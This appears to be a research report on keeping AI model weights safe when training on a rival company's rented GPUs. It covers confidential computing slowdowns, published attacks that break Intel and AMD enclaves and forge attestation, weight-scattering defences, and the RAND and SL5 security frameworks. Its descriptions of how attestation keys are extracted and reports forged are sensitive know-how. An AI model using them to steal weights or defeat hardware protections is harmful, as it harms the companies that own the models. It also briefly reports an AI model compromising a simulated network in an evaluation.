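Asad and Grunseid had to put the GPU in debug mode to time individual commands. A tenant's attestation checks should reject a machine in debug mode, so the tenant's engineers can't use this method while the machine holds real weights. They can try to reproduce a fault on a separate machine with meaningless weights, but some faults appear only at full scale or on one defective chip.

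After some tests, a protected GPU appeared fully busy but ran slowly until the researchers restarted the machine, and one early measurement showed a loss of 16 percent when the true figure was 2 percent. The researchers treat this as a difficulty in testing rather than a slowdown caused by the protection. In a training run, though, a single GPU in this state could delay thousands of others, and the engineers would have fewer tools for finding it.

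### How much speed does training lose?

The most careful measurements come from an August 2026 study by Asad, Grunseid and Daniyal Khan, their colleague at Confidential.ai. The company sells confidential AI services, so it has an interest in showing that the overhead is low. The researchers ran each job with the protection on and off, using one machine with eight B200s and Intel processors.

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports tests of other models on eight B300s and on eight H200s, which are Hopper GPUs. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which also sells AI services that run in TEEs. Their tests include LoRA, a cheaper form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones.

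| GPUs | Model and type of training | Speed lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 41 billion parameters, 2-byte numbers | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | 41 billion parameters, 1-byte numbers | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 10% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 21% | Verma and Drean |
| 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% | Verma and Drean |
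| 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 18% | Verma and Drean |
| 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% | Verma and Drean |

With 2-byte numbers, a training step for the 41-billion-parameter model took 13.95 seconds without protection and 15.8 seconds with it. Asad and Grunseid call this a 13 percent slowdown because each step takes 13 percent longer, which means 12 percent less work gets done in a given time. If a whole cluster slowed down no more than this, a 90-day run would take about 102 days.

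The main training run for a new model updates all the weights and keeps the GPUs busy with calculation, so the LoRA results probably overstate how much the protection would slow it. Verma and Drean explain that LoRA reduces the arithmetic in each step but not the coordination around it, which the protection slows. The remaining results show speed losses of 10 to 21 percent. It isn't clear why Verma and Drean's losses are higher than most of Asad and Grunseid's, since the two teams used different models and training software. Verma and Drean ran each training test once with the protection on and once with it off, typically measuring 80 to 100 steps.

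Companies use smaller number formats to speed up training, but for this model the unprotected step took slightly longer with 1-byte numbers (14.5 seconds) than with 2-byte numbers (13.95 seconds). Asad and Grunseid attribute the larger loss with 1-byte numbers to communication, which takes up more of a shorter step. That makes sense in general, but here the 1-byte step wasn't shorter. Their advice to use 2-byte numbers for protected training fits their test, but it may not hold for software that runs faster with 1-byte numbers.

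### Is encryption the cause?

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to the encrypted NVLink connections between GPUs. The protection didn't slow the calculations or the GPUs' access to their own memory. In a separate test on four B200s, the protection slowed an all-reduce from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. The paper lists this as a 10 percent loss, although the drop between those figures is 16 percent. The delay for a small message between GPUs rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

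Verma and Drean agree that the loss arises when GPUs communicate, but they don't think encryption is the main reason. In their tests, the protection added 10 to 15 microseconds to every small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper doesn't encrypt its NVLink traffic, so encryption can't explain the delay there. They suspect that Nvidia's firmware does extra work before each exchange, whatever its size.

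Blackwell also loses a feature in protected mode. Nvidia's switches can normally add up the GPUs' numbers as the data passes through, which reduces traffic and leaves the GPUs free for other calculations. A Blackwell switch is outside the protected environment and receives only encrypted data, which it can't add, so the GPUs have to exchange more data and do the additions themselves. Hopper doesn't have this problem because its switches are inside the protected environment.

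Verma and Drean have the better explanation. Gemma lost 18 percent on H200s, where there was no NVLink encryption. Judging by Asad and Grunseid's own numbers, slower links also don't seem to be enough to explain the whole loss. If the all-reduce speeds from their four-GPU test applied to the 41-billion-parameter model, its GPUs would have to spend about 70 percent of each unprotected step on all-reduce to account for it. That is possible, but high for a well-tuned job.

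The cause of the slowdown determines whether it can be reduced. Asad and Grunseid describe the slowdown in training as a minimum set by the hardware, which software can't remove. If much of the delay comes from firmware, as Verma and Drean suspect, Nvidia might be able to reduce it, but outsiders can't because the firmware is closed. The switches' loss of the ability to add data is more permanent, since restoring it would mean trusting them with unencrypted data.

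### The improvements so far are in serving

Software changes have already removed most of the slowdown from protected serving. Asad and Grunseid found that with the standard version of SGLang, a program for serving models, protection slowed an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 by 34 to 39 percent. The GPU had to send each token to the processor through an encrypted bounce buffer, and SGLang waited for the transfer to finish before giving the GPU more work.

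Nvidia's fix moves the waiting to a separate part of the program, so the GPU can continue working. It reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. With this and other fixes, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1 percent of its performance in most of the single-GPU tests. A 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs lost about 3 percent.

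Nvidia's tests show similar results. A 397-billion-parameter model on B300s lost between 1.0 and 7.5 percent of its performance, depending on how many requests it handled at once and how long they were. Nvidia advertises "98% of performance", which is accurate for only some of these tests. The figure also applies only to serving. A tenant that used it to plan a training run would badly underestimate the number of GPUs it needed.

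Earlier measurements of training on protected Hopper GPUs showed a much larger slowdown. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (January 2025) reported that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as it did without protection, and up to 41.64 times as long for one language model. The software had divided the gradients into many small pieces and encrypted each one separately. Larger pieces helped a great deal, but training still took 3.03 times as long. Verma and Drean know of only one earlier paper on several Hopper GPUs, presumably this one, and note that it used emulated drivers.

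Those figures are weak evidence about a modern eight-GPU machine, but they are a warning about larger clusters. The researchers found that the number of encrypted operations in each all-reduce grew in proportion to the number of GPUs. Traffic between protected machines is still encrypted in software, so a tenant that simply connected hundreds of them could face a similar problem.

### Keeping a cluster's administrators away from the keys

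EnclaveX, which Schambach and colleagues designed to keep keys from a cluster's administrators, is intended for training as well as serving. The tenant writes a policy that identifies the approved training program. A module inside each virtual machine measures the program when it starts, and a key service in a separate TEE checks the measurement against the policy before sending any keys.

The researchers tested only serving, on a single H200 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Nvidia's protected mode reduced speed by 63 percent when the GPU handled one request at a time and by 35 percent when it handled 64, but EnclaveX itself caused no measurable slowdown. Checking the processor and GPU took 1.16 seconds, and checking the application took about 0.015 seconds more. These times are somewhat optimistic, because the checking service ran on the same machine and the researchers had to skip a few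 checks that their software didn't support. Even so, a tenant can check many machines at once, so the delay should hardly matter in a run that lasts weeks.

Two of the four authors work for Scontain, which makes the software underlying EnclaveX. The design addresses a weakness in rented clusters, but nobody has shown that it works for a training job spread across many machines. EnclaveX also makes debugging harder for the tenant because it disables the memory dumps that engineers often examine after a crash.

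### The largest protected training job

In the largest protected training job with published measurements, Verma and Drean updated all 70 billion weights of Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300 GPUs. This was a short performance test that started from Meta's finished model.

Verma and Drean mention that Tinfoil worked with another company, Workshop Labs, on private post-training of a larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, using several Hopper GPUs. Post-training is further training after the main run to improve a model's skills and behavior. Kimi K2 Thinking is an open model with about a trillion parameters. Verma and Drean don't give the number of GPUs, the slowdown or the method. Both companies have a commercial interest in private AI, and this brief mention isn't enough to judge how well the system worked.

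The job was almost certainly much smaller than the model's size suggests. Eight H200s together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, while the common set-up for training a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes. If the companies used a single machine, they must have compressed the weights and trained only a small part of the model or a set of added weights, as in LoRA.

Protected post-training could be valuable to an AI company that does its main training in its own data centers. It would be much less useful if the company had done the main training unprotected on the same host's machines, because the host could already have copied weights containing most of the model's knowledge.

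A leading model's main training run might use 20,000 GPUs, 2,500 times as many as Verma and Drean's test. Lambda, a cloud company, advertises networks that can connect up to 41,000 or 128,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, depending on the technology. The published tests show that protected training works inside the basic unit of such a cluster, but not that the units can work together at an acceptable speed.

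### What has Nvidia announced?

Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks would make each protected unit nine times as large. In January 2026, Nvidia expected partners to offer them in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia. By June, the launch was due in the fall, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. On its product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises speeds close to those of unprotected machines but gives no results for training.

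The page also doesn't mention links between racks. A cluster of 41,000 GPUs would contain about 570 racks, and a training run would constantly send gradients between them. If protected Vera Rubin GPUs still can't use the direct network route, this traffic will have to take a slower one.

Nvidia's DOCA software, which runs on separate networking hardware, can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. That is 100 gigabytes per second, about ten times the speed Asad and Grunseid measured between a processor and a protected B200. DOCA would protect weights from a rival host only if the tenant held the keys and the data stayed encrypted from the GPU to the networking hardware. Otherwise the host might be able to read the data before DOCA encrypted it.

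Nvidia's newest offer, Confidential Bare Metal, lets developers of leading models run sensitive work on whole physical machines in other companies' data centers. It launched on 21 October, according to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Sina. Nvidia says the AI company operates and verifies the environment itself, which keeps the host outside the trusted boundary. This could suit training well, since a tenant that uses every GPU in a machine has little need for the host's hypervisor. But Nvidia's product page doesn't explain whether the service protects traffic between machines, and it includes no measurements.

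The hosts in question have access to the technology. Tech Edition lists Microsoft Azure and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. SpaceXAI also uses it in a product with Dell to protect model weights on other companies' premises, according to Nvidia's page. None of this shows that Anthropic or any other tenant trains a model under this protection.

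### Computing on encrypted data

In principle, a tenant could avoid trusting the chip maker by never decrypting the weights on the host's machines. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the tenant can read. But encryption makes each number much larger, and the computer must keep cleaning up errors that build up during the calculation. A common rule of thumb is that the work takes at least a thousand times as long. At a thousand times, a 90-day training run would take almost 250 years. This is only a rough guide, since there is no established figure for training a large language model this way, but it helps explain why Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered such methods impractical even for serving. Cryptographers can also prove that a computer performed a calculation correctly, which Allen, Anchuri and colleagues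 (2026) call verifiable computing in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Such a proof would show the tenant that the host had trained the model as agreed, but the host would normally need to see the weights to produce it.

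## How have these protections been broken?

In September and October 2025, researchers broke the protections on Intel's and AMD's server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machines, and both companies replied that they don't promise to stop physical attacks. In 2026 other researchers broke AMD's protection using only software, a kind of attack AMD does promise to stop.

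### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

The three attacks of 2025 all exploit the connection between a server's processor and its memory chips. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. WireTap targets Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, then extended the work to TDX, SEV-SNP and machines with DDR5, a newer generation of memory.

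Intel and AMD replied briefly. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), on Battering RAM, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), on TEE.fail, both rule out a fix for the same reason.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
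|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Access needed | Motherboard, plus privileged software access | Server hardware | Server hardware, plus control of the operating system |
| Reported cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What it exposed | Data in protected memory | Attestation key | Attestation keys on Intel; a program's signing keys on AMD |
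| Maker's response | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

TEE.fail matters most to an AI company because it works on recent processors. Chuang and colleagues took attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They also ran AI software with no protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by using a report from a GPU in a different computer. They did not have to break into the GPU.

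None of the three demonstrations involved copying a large model's weights, but they showed that the equipment is far cheaper than experts had thought. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a similar set-up.

Part of the problem is that these processors use weaker memory encryption so that they can protect more memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognize repeated values without the key. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on reducing the danger of physical attacks, identifies this as a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers used stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors through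 an update, so a full repair requires new chips.

### Attacks that need only software

A host can carry out a software attack without opening a machine, and might be able to repeat it on thousands of machines. AMD designed SEV-SNP to stop this kind of attack, so the company can't dismiss these findings as out of scope.

In *Fabricked*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde broke SEV-SNP using only software that a cloud company normally controls (the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware). They could read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, forge attestation reports and turn on debugging without detection. They told AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged the flaw and planned to list it publicly. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* points out that AMD's security model treats the start-up firmware as untrusted because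 cloud providers control it.

The same group at ETH Zurich found a related weakness. In *Breakfast*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde showed that a hypervisor could trick AMD's security processor into writing values the attacker chose. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a separate flaw that could let a malicious hypervisor interfere with programs inside a protected virtual machine. AMD has released fixes for this second flaw.

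*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrates an attack on EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, that extracts the secret from which AMD's attestation keys are made. An attacker with this secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version. The attack needs full control of the host's software and firmware, but no physical tampering. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws involved and published a notice about it in May 2026.

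Most of these results concern AMD, but that is only weak evidence that Intel's processors are safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's equivalent checks too, but gave up because Intel doesn't document them. In August 2025, Intel (2025) announced updates for flaws in some Xeon 6 processors that it rated as high in severity. The flaws could give an attacker extra privileges when the machine was using SGX or TDX.

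Some software attacks also fall outside what the makers promise to prevent. A research tool called TDXRay lets a host trace which parts of memory a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX is using, but not what they contain. AMD assessed the study's relevance to its own products in a document also titled *TDXRay*, and concluded that the techniques were already known and out of scope. It advised programmers to write code whose timing and memory use don't depend on secret data. Patterns of memory use can reveal something about what a program is doing, but they fall far short of a copy of the weights.

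### What about GPUs?

The main GPU attacks published in 2026 targeted graphics cards that were not running in Nvidia's protected mode. These attacks use Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that lets a program alter data it has no permission to access.

GPUBreach, an attack from the University of Toronto, uses an Nvidia card to gain full control of the host computer. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, it works even when the standard hardware defense that Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft all recommend is turned on. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. GeForge's developers demonstrated it on a consumer card, the RTX 3060, and reported that both attacks could also take over a machine with a workstation card.

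These attacks need only permission to run programs on the GPU, so they mainly threaten the host and other customers on the same machine. A rival host would gain little from them because it already controls the computer. But they show that researchers are now looking closely at GPU memory.

TEE.fail is more relevant to a tenant with a rival host, although it attacks the processor. The processor's report ties a GPU to a particular virtual machine. Once someone can forge that report, a genuine GPU report no longer shows where the weights will go.

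### When the data center's owner is the suspect

According to Gu and colleagues, the designers of confidential computing assume that an attacker may have physical access to the machine. But AMD and Intel don't promise to stop someone who attaches equipment to a running machine. Encrypted memory should still defeat a technician who takes away a machine that is switched off.

*AMD SEV-SNP* states openly that AMD's design trusts the company that owns the hardware but distrusts the company that runs the hypervisor, even though they are usually the same company. The primer argues that the physical attacks Battering RAM and TEE.fail "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude such attacks. That is a fair reading of AMD's specification, which never covered them. But a rival willing to tamper with its hypervisor to steal weights would presumably also be willing to open the machine.

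The makers have practical reasons for the exclusion. Nobody can make a chip that resists every laboratory attack, and stronger encryption would take up memory or slow the machine down. The makers also count on the data center to supply the physical security that the processor lacks. *TEE Anchor* argues that machines in closely guarded data centers are harder to attack because an attacker who can't reach a machine can't attach anything to it.

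Whether a physical attack is practical depends on the attacker. An outsider who breaks in over the internet can't carry one out. A curious technician can reach the hardware, but guards and cameras make it risky to install anything. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), so a technician would need an accomplice with administrator rights.

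If the owner's executives order the theft, the attackers can include both technicians and administrators, and the data center's security protects them. A company that rents out billions of dollars' worth of chips could easily have paid $170,000, so the low price of the equipment makes little difference. KU Leuven names data center maintenance staff as one possible route for Battering RAM and warns that the attack can leave no trace.

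After TEE.fail, several blockchain services began to check that their machines were in known data centers, or to accept only particular processors they knew were in secure places. Many of these services had let anyone contribute a machine, so the change excludes most people who might tamper with one at home. It doesn't help an AI company whose rival owns the data center, because the machines are already in the expected place. Chuang and colleagues advise TEE users to make sure they trust their cloud provider, but a company that rents machines from a rival uses confidential computing because it doesn't trust the rival.

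The chip makers' promises are easy to misunderstand. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article from October 2025, criticizes companies that use these technologies for "exaggerated promises and misconceptions". The usual assurance is that data stays safe even if an attacker takes over the server's whole operating system. A customer could easily assume this covers an attacker who owns the server.

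AMD sometimes does more than it promises. After BadRAM, a 2024 attack by some of the researchers behind Battering RAM, AMD added a memory check at startup and included the result in the attestation report. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announced fixes for a flaw that let an attacker with physical access run code on the security processor, although AMD considered this flaw out of scope too. A tenant has reason to ask for these updates because firmware can correct some physical weaknesses, though not the repetition in the memory encryption.

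### Why does one stolen key matter so much?

Someone who extracts a signing key from a genuine chip can use it to sign a report on any computer, including one with no protection. The report can contain whatever software measurement the tenant expects, and it will pass the signature and certificate checks because the key belongs to a real processor.

Suppose a host has 10,000 protected machines and someone extracts the key that one of them uses to sign its reports. The other 9,999 may be intact, but the tenant can no longer be sure that a report comes from one of them. If the tenant's key service accepts even one forged report, it sends the decryption key for the weights to a machine that the host can read, and the host can then decrypt the weights.

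A tenant can limit the damage by accepting only the chips it has agreed to rent. A key stolen from any other chip would then be useless. The restriction helps less if the stolen key comes from one of the approved chips, as it might when the host is the thief.

### Revoking keys and updating firmware

When a chip maker learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate by adding it to a published list. Verifiers that check the list then reject any report signed with that key. Revoking one chip's certificate affects only one machine. The maker has a strong reason to avoid revoking the certificate for a whole family of processors, because that would also cut off every customer with uncompromised chips in that family.

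University researchers tell the maker about their attacks, so it can revoke the affected certificates. A rival that secretly extracted a key would not tell the maker, and the key's certificate would remain valid until the theft was discovered.

Firmware updates deal with flaws that affect many chips at once. AMD links each signing key to the firmware version, so that someone who breaks old firmware can't pretend to be running new firmware. The chip hashes its root secret repeatedly, and newer firmware receives the result after fewer rounds. In a simplified version of the scheme that Shen and Qin describe, version numbers go up to 255, so version 27 would receive the result after 228 rounds and version 24 after 231. An attacker who broke version 24 could keep hashing to find the keys for older versions, but couldn't find the key for version 27 because nobody can run a hash backwards. A tenant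 that insists on version 27 or later is therefore safe from a flaw in version 24.

This protection fails if the attacker obtains the root secret, because the key for every firmware version comes from it. The tenant could then insist on the newest firmware and still receive a forgery. *AMD SEV-SNP* reports that AMD patched the flaw used in the first step of the attack on Milan. But an update can't replace a secret built into the chip, so a copy of it made before the patch would still work. Shen and Qin demonstrated their attack only on Milan, so a cautious tenant could refuse processors of that generation.

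The host has to install the updates, so a dishonest host can skip them to keep old flaws exploitable. After a researcher announced extracting an SGX key from an older platform, Intel replied in April 2026 that the machine lacked recent updates and that the work relied on flaws it had already addressed, some known since 2017 (Intel, 2026). A tenant that checks firmware versions before releasing a key would reject such a machine.

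Version numbers don't always show whether a fix is in place. When AMD repaired the physical-access flaw it announced in August 2026, the update for Milan left one of the version numbers unchanged. AMD identifies the fix by a separate marker in its attestation reports, so a tenant has to check for that marker as well. AMD had released the updates for its main server processors in November and December 2025, eight months or more before it published the details, so tenants that kept to the latest firmware were already protected when the flaw was announced.

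### Scattering the weights in memory

Model weights are unencrypted in a GPU's memory, behind access controls. CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, is meant to make a copy of that memory hard to use if an attacker gets past those controls. The researchers also point out a second gap in confidential computing: a single unprotected machine in a cluster is enough to break the protection.

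Software that serves models normally stores the weights in long, unbroken blocks, roughly in the order the model uses them, so a raw copy of the memory is fairly easy to turn back into a working model. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pieces. It can also rearrange them while the model is running. The serving software keeps a record of where the weights are, so the model's answers don't change. CloakLM also fills the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it.

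Jain and colleagues tested it on Nvidia L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Ordinary software | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an 8-billion-parameter model in unbroken stretches of memory | 91% | 2% |
| Most model data rebuilt from a memory copy in about eight hours | 11 gigabytes | No more than about 64 megabytes |
| Time to copy 48 gigabytes from the GPU | 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |

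The researchers measured no slowdown from CloakLM in normal operation. Each rearrangement took about 1.5 to 3 seconds, but they found the effect negligible if the software did this no more than about once every 1,000 steps. The extra traffic added 9.1 seconds to loading for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds for the largest. They contrast CloakLM's overhead with a delay of 10 to 20 percent for confidential computing, but that figure comes from older studies, and Asad and Grunseid found much smaller losses when serving models on Blackwell.

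The evidence that CloakLM stops thieves is weaker than the evidence that it adds little overhead. Jain and colleagues simulated an attack on a GPU connection in software rather than tapping a real one, and they protected only a small model that sorts inputs into two groups. The attacker's rebuilt copy was 50 percent accurate, no better than guessing, compared with about 90 percent for the original. In the memory-copying test, the attacker rearranged the model's pieces until it produced a known answer. The researchers accept that determined attackers may find better methods, and they aim only to make theft cost more than training an equivalent model.

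CloakLM assumes that the tenant can trust the operating system, hypervisor and firmware on the machine that serves the model, but anyone who controls these could read the record of where the pieces are. A tenant that rents an ordinary virtual machine from a rival therefore gets little protection from CloakLM. It might be more useful inside a protected virtual machine, which would hide the record from the hypervisor, but the researchers did not test that combination.

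## What do published security frameworks ask for on rented computers?

Published frameworks describe how AI companies should protect their weights against spies and thieves, but few cover theft by the owner of the computers. Much of this work uses a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. On that scale, an AI company can reach the level meant to stop industrial espionage without using confidential computing, so its host could still read the weights in memory.

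### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including US national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and each class can do everything the classes below it can. Each security level is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers to be stopped | Measures that matter most on rented computers |
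|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Use of a cloud provider's data center; encryption of stored weights where practical |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards and visitor records; all encryption keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, dishonest insiders, industrial spies | A secure cloud network; routine searches for unauthorized devices; access to weights only through restricted software |
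| SL4 | OC4: ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Confidential computing, when available; limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
| SL5 | OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, and experts estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. RAND generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level where the corresponding attackers had a realistic chance of success. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 should also have everything from SL1 to SL3. RAND offers these lists as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a complete standard or a test of compliance.

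RAND mostly treats cloud companies as a source of protection. The only physical security measure it lists for SL1 is using their data centers. Two of its 38 methods of theft could also cover cloud companies: attacks through the services and equipment a company uses, and attacks through vendors that hold its information. From SL3 upward, RAND says a company's suppliers should be as secure as the company itself. A large cloud provider could easily meet that requirement and still be able to read a tenant's weights.

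The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly on only two subjects, one of which was confidential computing. They considered it the strategic next step for protecting weights, although RAND judged that it was not ready for production in mid-2024. The experts disagreed much more about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

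No leading AI company publishes a security level that an outsider has verified. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on SL5, estimated that most of these companies were completing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. That personal estimate is now a year and a half old. If it was right, most of the companies had not reached the level that includes confidential computing.

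RAND has since adapted the scale to algorithmic insights, the methods and ideas behind a model, which a company also exposes when it trains on a rival's computers. In this 2026 work, RAND identifies 44 ways to steal these insights and proposes five levels of protection, again matched to the five classes of attacker.

### Where does a rival host belong on the scale?

Going by RAND's examples, a rival that steals weights belongs in OC3, which includes industrial espionage organizations. A company that wanted to stop such a rival would therefore aim for SL3. But SL3 does not include confidential computing, the one measure meant to protect against the machine's owner.

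RAND may have placed confidential computing at SL4 because the technology was immature, or because extracting weights from a running machine seemed to require an intelligence agency. Extraction is hard for outsiders because they must first gain control of the machine. The owner already has that control, so on an ordinary rented server, an administrator with modest hacking skills could copy the memory.

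RAND's scale doesn't fit a large cloud company well because it combines an attacker's money, skill, staff, existing access and infrastructure into a single ranking. This works reasonably well for most attackers, since a group with more money usually has better hackers too. A large cloud company has a budget and workforce closer to those of an intelligence agency than a criminal gang, and more access to its own machines than any outside attacker could get. But it would need very little hacking skill to steal the weights unless the tenant used confidential computing. RAND acknowledges that the scale simplifies, and advises companies to adjust their security when an attacker doesn't fit it.

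RAND's estimates also depend on whether an attacker would accept the risk. This makes the host less of a threat, because a cloud company has much more to lose from being caught than a criminal gang does. A tenant could reasonably conclude that its host is very capable of stealing the weights but unlikely to try, a combination that none of the five classes covers.

Several of the measures also assume that the defender controls the site. At SL3, staff regularly search the premises for intruders and unauthorized devices. On rented premises, the host's staff would normally do this, and they would not report a device that their own managers had approved. SL4 requires four independent layers of security and SL5 requires eight, but layers run by the same host are not independent if the host is trying to steal the weights.

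RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights in secret. It warns that companies will find their weights much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operating on their own soil. A rival host has the same advantage on a smaller scale, because it already controls the place where the theft would happen.

Two of the methods on RAND's list are closer to the rival host's position. In an "organizational leverage" attack, an adversary uses an investment or business partnership to get access that looks legitimate, so SL4 includes vetting investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic and rent computers to it, although there is no public evidence that any of them has used its position this way. In "organizationally approved access", a company's leaders cooperate with the theft. RAND means the leaders of the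 company that holds the sensitive material, but on rented computers the host's leaders are in much the same position.

Cheap AI hacking is another problem for a scale based on human attackers. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access. If an attack that once needed a skilled team costs a few hundred dollars, an attacker's budget and staff become a poor guide to what it can do. Cheap attacks make outsiders more dangerous to both the host and the tenant, but they matter less when the attacker is a rival host, which never needed to break in.

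### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its members include security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and firms that rent out data center space. Thiergart argued that SL5 would need AI companies, the largest cloud companies and the US government to work together.

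The group released a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. It covers only measures that companies must plan long in advance, such as those involving buildings and chips.

An AI company following the draft would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, it would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", which run only software that the company has tested and signed. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, as a last defense. An engineer could not log in to an enclave and try out new code. Most research would take place outside the enclaves, on machines that can't read the weights.

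Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and no network can link it directly to an enclave elsewhere. A company that needed to move more data than the limit allowed would have to carry it between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues recognize that this might make training across several sites impossible. As a speculative example, they suggest that a company could carry gradients between sites once a day. In the protected training test of a 41-billion-parameter model described earlier, the GPUs combined their gradients every 15.8 seconds, or about 5,500 times a day, so a training method that combined them between sites only once a day would have to be very different.

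The draft also calls for stronger protection than Nvidia's current AI chips provide. The chip itself should block the host computer from accessing the chip's memory, and nobody who controls that computer should be able to turn the protection off. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, this isolation depends partly on a protected environment in the main processor. TEE.fail showed that relying on the processor this way is dangerous.

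Thiergart and colleagues also want physical protection wherever weights are unencrypted, including in the chip's calculating circuits and memory. They want chips to prevent an attacker from combining approved operations in a way that leaks data. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the main processor and has the chip's firmware check the sequence of tasks. Chip makers would have to design such features years before a chip went on sale.

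The draft tells AI companies to write their security requirements into chip purchase contracts and to test a sample of chips on delivery. This is harder for a tenant than for a company that buys its own chips, because the host usually signs those contracts and receives the chips. The tenant would have to persuade a competitor to demand features whose main purpose is to keep that competitor from getting the model weights.

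The rules for entering the building are even harder to apply on a rival's site. Anyone who hasn't passed the strictest of five levels of vetting, including suppliers' staff, needs a constant escort in the protected areas, and two authorized people must always be present. If the tenant did the vetting, the host's technicians would have to repair their own company's machines while the tenant's employees watched.

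If the host ran the program instead, its own security chief or site manager could certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a private company's certificate for itself provides meaningful assurance. It would provide very little to a tenant worried about theft by the host. The draft could work on rented premises if the tenant had a separate building or hall and controlled the entrance. It would be very hard to apply in a shared site like Colossus 2 unless the two companies' areas were completely separate.

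### A data center for serving only

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a narrower way to reach SL5. It describes a facility built to run finished models for users while protecting the models from the most advanced states. RAND believes companies could build one now with proven technology.

The design first divides the facility into strictly separated parts, so an intruder who reached the part that handles outside requests would not automatically gain access to the part that holds the weights.

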